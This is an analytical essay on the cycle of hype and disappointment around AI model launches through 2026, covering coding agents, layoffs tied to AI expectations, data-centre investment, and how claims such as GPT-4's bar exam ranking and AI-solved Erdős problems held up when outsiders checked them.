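The mood had changed by February 2026, mainly because of coding agents, which take an instruction in plain English, write a program, run it, and find and correct the faults. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that they had undergone a "phase change" and had started working in December, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Many developers were then using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Neither had a launch as big as GPT-5's, and people changed their minds by using the models.

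On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The technology blog Tao of Mac (2026) tried both on some large existing projects, where they found a few problems. It called both models "incremental updates", decent upgrades without any amazing breakthroughs, though other developers thought that everything had changed.

Both can be right, because small improvements in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to build an app, and one unnoticed error ruins the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds about 36% of the time, and somebody has to watch it. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A reviewer who looks at single steps sees an improvement of four percentage points, while the person who used to watch the agent no longer has to.

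### "Something Big Is Happening"

The best-known expression of the new mood was "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words that Matt Shumer posted on X. Shumer is the chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool. Fortune published a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), on 11 February. In it he compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas that would change the world within about three weeks. He thought AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

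Shumer's evidence came mostly from his own job. He said that he now described an app in plain English, left his computer for four hours and came back to a finished product, which the AI had opened and tested itself. He argued that AI had changed coding first because AI companies had concentrated on it to speed up their own research, and that law, finance, medicine and accounting would follow. In the original post he said this would take one to five years, and thought less was more likely. He thought the public was calm because people relied on old impressions and free versions of the software. Those who had tried ChatGPT in 2023 had been right to find it limited, he said, but had not looked again. He advised readers to pay for the best model, spend an hour a day trying to get it to do real work, and save some money.

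Matt Shumer's post had more than 55 million views within 24 hours (Kahn, 2026, *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*). A week later it had over 80 million, according to Olson (2026), who complained in *The AI panic ignores something important* that the panic had run ahead of the evidence. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read it to the end. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) recommended reading the essay for its psychology, not its argument. He noted that investors had sold software shares the week before and were now looking for the next industry to panic about.

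Some critics attacked Shumer's credibility. Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype". om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) reports that in 2024 Shumer announced what he called the world's top open-source model, Reflection 70B. Independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results, and Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. That is a good reason to discount his anecdotes, but other developers were reporting similar experiences the winter his essay appeared.

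Others objected to his tone. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply in Fortune, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do long and complex tasks at record speed. But they thought the pandemic comparison would frighten people and push legislators to restrict a tool that anyone with a smartphone could use. They work for organisations that favour light regulation, and the laws they recommended included a "right to compute".

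The most substantial replies concerned speed. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, while AI adoption depends on markets, regulation, procurement, liability rules and organisational inertia. A hospital or a bank, for example, has to decide to buy an AI system, connect it to its records and accept the blame for its mistakes. Shumer had already conceded that regulated industries and jobs in which somebody must take legal responsibility would change more slowly, though he called these delays temporary.

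Kahn, who had predicted in a book that AI would transform office work by 2029, explained why coding might be a poor guide to other jobs. Bad code often fails to run, and programmers can write automatic tests for many of the other errors, so an agent can check its own work and AI companies can train it on millions of attempts without human grading. There is no such test for a legal brief or a treatment plan. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, human experts agreed with one another about AI output only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn concluded that an automatic check might be wrong a third of the time, which few companies could accept. He added that human checkers become complacent as errors become rarer, and that many large firms have no easy way to give an agent access to their data.

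The GDPval figures are weaker evidence than Kahn suggested. If experts agree with each other only 71% of the time, a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is nearly as consistent, and much of the disagreement must be about taste. Firms already accept such disagreement when people do the work. His points about access, liability and complacent reviewers are stronger because a better model would not solve those problems.

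Marcus's objection has held up less well. He said that no AI system could reliably do every five-hour task that humans can, and that Shumer had left out how often the models failed on the best-known measure of such tasks. As of late 2026, models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail on some, so Shumer's description of an app that is "usually perfect" remains too optimistic for most users, but he was right about the direction of progress.

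Shumer's timescale looks worse. In a *New York Times* passage reposted by Currier (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat accepted that the tools could eventually replace many jobs, but asked whether the people "inside the A.I. hype loop" were right about how fast. In June, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there was already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it crosses some threshold of ability. Their example was software engineering, where the tools are strongest and regulation is light (Willison, 2026). Shumer had chosen the same profession as his early warning for everyone else, so their example counts heavily against a forecast of sudden change. It is weaker evidence against slow change, and employment among the youngest workers in exposed occupations was already lagging.

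### The launches of autumn 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*, added "that you can't use just yet" to the company's claim. ("Aligned" means that a model behaves as its developers intend.) The next day Hale (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, described a major upgrade for businesses, though experts had concerns. Restricted initial access had become more common since April, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Restricting access prevents the first-day flood of screenshots that had hurt GPT-5, but it also leaves the public with little except the company's description. Astra's reputation seems to have lasted, as reviewers still treated it as the leading model for difficult work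 two months later. By December OpenAI had followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google's Gemini 4 had a rougher start. Gemini 3 had been a great success in November 2025, but Google then abandoned its planned successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, because it missed internal targets, and several of the company's best-known researchers left. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in an article's headline that Gemini "is cooked", slang for finished, and put Google's chance of leading the field again at zero.

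On 30 September Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Within a day Bloomberg reported that some Google employees thought it did worse in real use than its leading benchmark scores suggested, particularly in coding and web page design. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn summarised the story (鲍, *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, "Chasing benchmark scores but mediocre in practice"). The suspicion was that Google had optimised the model for the tests, a practice known in the industry as "benchmaxxing". Edwin Chen, the founder of the AI data company Surge AI, compared it to boasting about a child's score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Another Google employee told Bloomberg that people inside the company broadly agreed that Gemini 4 was a frontier model. Google called the doubts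 inaccurate and stood by the model's performance (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*).

Almost nobody outside Google could check either version until 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was open to developers, businesses and consumers. Google then released three more versions, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between late October and 18 November. Carbon topped an overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines the results of many benchmarks. Users on X were especially enthusiastic about Neon, and some said it had fixed everything they disliked about Gemini.

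凤凰网's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) ("To apologise to Gemini, please join the queue") describes a mock form for apologising to Google that SemiAnalysis posted on 20 November. The excuses the firm had ticked included that it had only read what people said on X and that a room-mate who worked at Anthropic had persuaded it that Gemini was finished. It also crossed out a word of its August headline to leave "Gemini cooked", meaning roughly that Google had done something impressive. Arthur Douillard, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that his team had kept a printout of the August article on their desks and that some of its criticisms had been true at the time.

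SemiAnalysis had been wrong about whether Google could catch up, but the apology doesn't mean that Bloomberg's sources were wrong too. Those employees had been complaining about Argon, while most of the praise in November was for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, so they may have been right about the model they had used. Carbon's ranking also rests partly on benchmarks, which the employees distrusted.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, together with Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards for approved organisations. The reaction was much calmer. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) led with the lower price and faster output. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's coverage, which connected the release to a recent outside assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own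 research. The worry there is that models are improving too fast, which is almost the reverse of the complaint about GPT-5.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also made more specific claims than "PhD-level expert". It reported solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check, which the model produced in 30 hours. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) told readers that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and advised using it for long or difficult jobs. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, called it "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities were close to general but uneven.

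Anthropic's results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, fit Mowshowitz's advice. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the projects, against about 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who asks for a recipe or a polite email may not notice that the success rate on whole projects has doubled, because the older model already did those smaller tasks well. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023. As models improve, more people will find that a new release makes no difference to them, even if it is a large improvement for others.

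### Surge and disappointment

Of these launches, only GPT-5 clearly went from high hopes to quick disappointment and then partial recovery. The winter's coding agents had modest launches, and excitement grew as people used them. The Gemini 4 launch began with low expectations, met doubts before the public could try the model, and ended in an apology, all in about seven weeks. Fable 5.2 was generally well received, with no visible crash in opinion in its first weeks.

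Earlier expectations explain much of this. Altman had promised so much that GPT-5 could hardly surprise anyone, whereas SemiAnalysis had expected so little of Google that any leading model would have made its forecast look bad. Access also mattered, because GPT-5 reached ChatGPT's users within days, faults included, while the first arguments about Gemini 4 relied on benchmark scores and leaks. OpenAI had also taken away something people liked, and better test scores could not make up for that.

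All of these reactions come from journalists, analysts and keen users, who post and change their minds quickly. They also disagreed in the same week, as Shumer and Tao of Mac did over Opus 4.6, so a history of the mood depends a lot on whom one quotes. Judging by these launches, the first week's reaction is a poor guide to how good a model is, and it can be too favourable or too harsh.

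## Who raises expectations around a launch, and what do those expectations set in motion?

The argument about a new model usually starts before anyone outside the company can use it. On 7 August 2024 Altman posted a photograph of strawberries in a garden. "Strawberry" was the reported code name of an unreleased OpenAI project, and people spent the next five weeks guessing what it could do, until the company released its first reasoning model, o1. A teaser like this contains no claim that anyone can check, so people read their own hopes into it. The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters also spread when there was little information to check it against.

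### From teaser to headline

Shortly before a launch, the company often lets a few outsiders try the model if they agree to publish nothing until a set time. Their reviews then appear within minutes of the announcement, when hardly anyone else has anything to report. Willison, for example, had used GPT-5 for about two weeks by launch day, and called it his new favourite model but not a dramatic departure from earlier ones. Even honest testers can, as a group, give too rosy a picture, because the company picks them, many hope for another invitation, and they have had time to learn what the model does well. They may also have used a slightly different product, as with GPT-5, whose testers formed their opinions before the router broke.

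The company also chooses which test results to show. If two equally good models take the same 20 benchmarks, each will come out ahead on about ten, so each developer can truthfully publish a chart showing only its wins. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, blames researchers for much of the hype about AI, partly because they describe a high mark on a multiple-choice test as "language understanding". She also mentions the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to get better figures for its marketing.

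Demonstrations leave even more room for selection. In December 2023 Google introduced its first Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to chat in real time about a drawing and some objects on a table. Google had actually given the model still images and typed prompts, and had shortened its answers.

Once the public can use a model, the most extreme results spread fastest. Most uses are unremarkable, and people rarely post them. Journalists have to write about the release on the same day, and Thais notes that many lack the technical background to check what they are told. Researchers' own language can also inflate expectations. In its paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, DeepMind called the program "superhuman". That was true of its play, but the word suggests much more than skill at three board games.

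Headlines also favour breakthrough stories. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that scientists and journalists both tell such stories, and that these misrepresent the long, uncertain process behind most results. A model release is easy to present as a breakthrough because it has a date, but that date mostly reflects when the company was ready to publish.

Rebuttals then spread the claim further. Shumer's essay reached many readers through articles explaining why he was wrong. The New Inquiry's *Notes on "Notes on Hype"*, a commentary on an essay by the media scholar Powers (2012), suggests that almost nobody believes hype completely, and that the person who does is mostly an invention that lets everyone else feel clever. But sceptics still have to know about the product to explain why they haven't fallen for it. Rebuttals can still be useful, since a reader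 who learns that a demonstration was staged is better informed. However, the amount of discussion in launch week is a poor measure of how many people believe the company.

### How promises become requirements

Since the 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied what such promises do, whether or not they come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) starts from the point that a new technology exists at first only in people's expectations of it. Those expectations attract money and staff, define people's roles, and justify decisions that would otherwise look reckless.

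Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar and one of the field's founders, described how promises about a technology turn into requirements. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable. If funders and colleagues accept the promise, they build it into budgets, research agendas and job descriptions, and the person who made it now has to deliver. Rivals have to respond too, because anyone who ignores the promise will seem to be falling behind.

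Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. Chip companies later built the trend, at a slower pace, into shared plans, and each supplier then had to meet the next date because it expected the others to meet it. Expectations about ChatGPT put similar pressure on Google. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. The managers had reason to respond even if they doubted some of what people said about ChatGPT, because customers and investors might believe it.

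Brown and Michael also argue that fierce competition pushes companies to make claims about an ever more distant future, because the present market is already crowded. This seems true of AI companies, which sell fairly similar chatbots and distinguish themselves partly by what they say about AGI.

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Supporters had presented animals as a convenient supply of organs, but doctors worried that patients' bodies would reject them or that diseases would cross from animals to people. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers, and held discussion groups with members of the public, to learn how people use their memories of old promises to judge new ones. People arguing about AI do this constantly. Optimists bring up the people who dismissed the internet, and sceptics bring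 up self-driving cars, which Musk called almost a solved problem in 2015. Thais used the same example in 2024, writing that safe driverless cars were still not immediately achievable. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so Musk's claim seems to have had some basis, though it was very premature.

### Who gains from high expectations

Big promises help AI laboratories raise the large amounts of money they need and hire from a small number of highly sought-after researchers. Thais describes a "novelty trap", in which researchers who depend on impatient investors exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down its safety problems. Exaggeration helps only up to a point, as Altman found with GPT-5, and companies sometimes try to lower expectations before a launch. Investors who own shares in AI companies gain when other people become more optimistic,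 while those who have bet against the companies gain when people become more pessimistic. Journalists gain readers from both optimistic and pessimistic stories.

Consultants can sell both excitement and caution to the same client. In May Gartner (2026) warned in a press release that cutting staff to make way for AI does not produce returns. In the same release, it forecast that spending on AI agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027, and described itself as "the World Authority on AI". The warning may well be right, but managers have a reason to buy advice whether they fear missing out or making an expensive mistake.

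Critics need an audience too, and dramatic warnings get more attention, though this doesn't show that any particular warning is false.

### *The AI Con* and criti-hype

The fullest attack on AI hype is *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender, the linguist who had criticised the pause letter, and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They object to the term "artificial intelligence" itself, which they see as a marketing label that covers many kinds of automation and so lets the success of one product lend credibility to another. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants benefits when a chatbot passes a bar exam, although the exam result is no evidence that the ranking software works.

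Bender and Hanna's main concern is that the hype gives employers and governments an excuse to take people's writing and art as training data, and to replace human services with cheaper and worse ones. In their view, automation rarely eliminates a job outright. More often it leaves someone working faster, under closer surveillance, and correcting a machine's mistakes without extra pay. They advise people to ask exactly which task a product automates, who benefits and what evidence there is that it works, and to refuse it if the answers are poor.

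These questions are the strongest part of the book, and they are useful however good the models become. A welfare chatbot can be a bad idea even when other AI systems are doing excellent mathematics. The book's account of the technology has aged less well. Bender and Hanna say the models generate text and media but do not think or reason. Whether a model "really" reasons is partly a matter of definition, but many readers will conclude that such a system can't do difficult intellectual work, and models have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

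Bender and Hanna also think that people who predict an AI utopia and people who predict a catastrophe make the same mistake, because both treat AI as a single force that acts on its own. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a related complaint before ChatGPT. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' claims about what a technology can do but presents it as harmful instead of good. He applied the term to the fear that Facebook's advertising could control people's behaviour, because much of the evidence for this power came from companies selling advertisements. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that researchers who say they care about the harms of technology prefer to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, instead of the ones already causing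 harm.

The 2023 pause letter, the best-known warning about AI companies, fits Vinsel's description of criti-hype because it relied heavily on two papers, *Sparks* and *GPTs are GPTs*, that came mostly from Microsoft and OpenAI themselves. Yet *Sparks* was broadly right about where the models' abilities were heading, and a critic who dismissed it because of who paid for it would have made a worse forecast than one who believed it. Criti-hype is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that a claim is wrong.

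### Whether insiders mean what they say

A common reply to both critiques is that many people at AI companies sincerely believe their own predictions. The best evidence is what they said in private or did against their own financial interest. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back.

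Warnings can also cost a company sales and invite regulation. Anthropic gave up revenue when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A sceptic could answer that the restriction was also good publicity, as academics said of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, and that large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin smaller ones. Because a company's warning about its own product can both hurt and help it, the warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's decision.

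People at AI laboratories can be sincere in their forecasts and still be wrong. Those who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to join a laboratory and stay there, so agreement among the staff is partly a result of who applied. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist whose work Brown and Michael draw on, found in a study of missile guidance that the people who built a system knew its uncertainties well, and that the most confident people were slightly removed from that work, among the system's users and managers. AI fits this pattern imperfectly, because some of the boldest forecasts come from engineers. The pattern may fit customers better, since an executive who has seen the demonstrations but never had to correct the output can easily be overconfident.

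### Building data centres before the profits arrive

The largest bets on AI's future are data centres, where companies train and run models. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' operating cash flow. If companies carry out their plans, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, investment from 2025 to 2032 will total $10.3 trillion, or about 3.6% of American GDP each year, a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took.

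Hopes of future profit drive this spending, along with what Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, calls a "race for first". This is van Lente's mechanism on a very large scale, since each company builds partly because the others are building. The financing makes it harder for companies to withdraw their promises. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift from companies' own cash towards leases, joint ventures and private loans, and lenders expect repayment even if customers don't turn up. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer companies' expectations from their spending. In their model, the planned investment makes sense if companies think a boom could make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They warn that the biggest spenders risk bankruptcy if expected profits don't grow to match.

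The AI boom has so far had a surprisingly small effect on the American economy. Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimated it in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumed that 75% of this went on imports, mostly computers. Statisticians count imported equipment as investment but then subtract it from GDP because another country produced it. That removes about one percentage point, so the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend, bring the total to about 0.6%.

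The boom has probably also crowded out other investment. In Furman's analysis, extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which hurts sectors such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Using his model, Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would lose about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after.

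Furman stresses that these figures come from a single model, and they leave out any gains in productivity. He thinks such gains have begun to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". His 0.3% is therefore an estimate of how expectations about AI have affected the economy. It would be much the same if the AI models were useless, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody rents the computers inside.

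### Cutting jobs for AI's potential

Some executives have also based staffing decisions on what they expect AI to do. *Harvard Business Review* surveyed more than 1,000 executives around the world in December 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100 percent increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* reports that most of the changes they had made because of AI were based on expectations, not on improvements they had already seen. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* gives figures that apparently come from the same survey. About 60% of organisations had laid people off or slowed hiring with some connection to AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. The first figure includes small cuts and slower hiring, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is still very wide.

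If accurate, these answers make it more plausible that expectations of AI, and not only its use, have reduced hiring of beginners in Denmark, but the survey doesn't establish this.

The most prominent layoffs tied to expectations about AI were at the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the cuts as a bet on where AI was heading. He also said that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, so it is hard to know how many would have lost their jobs anyway. Other employers use AI as a more attractive explanation for ordinary cost-cutting. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, described in NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs*, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial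 trouble.

People can also lose their jobs simply because AI is expensive, even if it never does any of their work. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, studied hundreds of announcements by American public companies over five years. Ma (2026) explains in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* that job cuts attributed to AI became more common as announcements of AI investment did, and that some companies cut staff first to free up money for AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* that more recent Gartner research also found many companies funding AI projects this way.

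Job cuts that American employers attribute to AI are rising from a low base. Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced cuts between January and October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in Hong (2026), *‘AI rebounding’*. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 750 finance executives from the previous winter. On average they expected AI to have almost no effect on staff numbers in 2026, although large companies expected a cut of 0.8%. Fortune (2026) calculated that the losses implied by this research would be nine times the 2025 count, or roughly half a million jobs, but called them "a rounding error" beside the whole workforce.

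Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI and automation to cause "at least some" reduction in headcount within two years. That would include an executive who expected a company of 10,000 people to cut ten jobs.

There is little sign that the cuts pay off. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were already trying AI agents or similar technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, but companies with good returns were no more likely to have cut staff than companies with poor ones. Ma suggests that layoffs may even make AI less useful. His team analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became much more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose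 staff felt better about AI also tended to be more productive. This doesn't prove that the layoffs caused the harm, because struggling companies may have both unhappier employees and more layoffs. Still, people who have seen AI replace a colleague have an obvious reason to be slow to teach it their own job.

### Companies that hired people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on a customer service chatbot until its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had gone too far. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting a "small number" of human agents again for complex and sensitive cases. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality, so it has changed how it uses the tools rather than abandoning them.

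Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but most of the surveys come from companies with something to sell. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar roles. Of these, 40% cited knowledge of the organisation that AI lacked, and 38% cited more need for human checking than they had expected. But 39% cited growing demand, which would lead a company to hire whether or not the AI had worked. The research firm Forrester says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and expects them to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, often by hiring offshore or at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*).

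SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, found that 19.1% of American respondents said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to come back. That figure is almost certainly wrong. It would amount to around 30 million people across the American workforce, while employers have cited AI in fewer than 180,000 announced cuts since the start of 2025. Announcements miss many job losses, but not on that scale. Either SHL's respondents were unusual or many of them interpreted the question very loosely.

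Bussewitz (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* that nobody really knows how often companies reverse such cuts. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told her that companies do not always publicise reversals, partly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. A company that replaces people with AI often announces it and gets a headline, but it may not announce hiring them back a year later.

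## Do launch claims hold up when outsiders check them?

The most famous claim about GPT-4 held up for about two months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the bar exam used in most American states, and estimates that this put it around the 90th percentile of candidates.

In May 2023 Eric Martínez published a re-evaluation that mainly questioned OpenAI's percentile estimate for GPT-4. American states hold the exam in July and February. Most July candidates come straight from law school, while the February group includes many people who failed in July, so a given score ranks higher in February. OpenAI's estimate appeared to use February results. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that Martínez found GPT-4 was only at the 68th percentile against July candidates. It did much better on the multiple-choice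 questions than on the written ones, where it ranked at the 15th percentile among qualified lawyers.

GPT-4 had still passed, as 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, and its predecessor had failed badly. The exaggeration was in the ranking, which made headlines. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, objected more broadly that one pass reveals little about how a model would handle real clients' problems. Even so, it called the result "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam require candidates to draft legal memos.

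### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them easy to state but hard to solve. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

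Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution himself, The Decoder explained. Weil deleted his post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, because forgotten papers can be hard to find, and finding ten of them would be useful to mathematicians. Sellke had described the results roughly accurately, and Weil made the false claim.

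Other people soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price announced on Christmas morning that an AI model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. On 4 January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on its search through 700 problems marked as open. The team had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Without checking the literature, it would have reported all thirteen as new.

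OpenAI's next big claim about Erdős held up. On 20 May 2026 it announced that an internal model had disproved his 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts had believed the conjecture. OpenAI published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed whether it was correct and how much it mattered. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation". OpenAI had a better model than at the time of Weil's post, only seven months earlier, and it had also asked experts to check the result before announcing it.

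In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000 in computing at list prices, but Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covered a dispute about credit. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to a paper.

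### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI answered Willison's question with its next release. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on around 9% of them, a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription.

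The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but the count isn't final, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day.

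About 45% of the manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn ones, came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Somebody writes a precise statement of the theorem and then its proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. In February, OpenAI had tried ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". With Lean, an expert no longer has to check a long argument line by line, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper.

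Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how translating a theorem into Lean can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a set of numbers that includes zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

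For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and the code seems to have been unfinished when the company published it. The code for the other 250 or so does state the main theorem. Xena notes that people had not yet run all the necessary tests on many of these, but sees no reason to expect failures.

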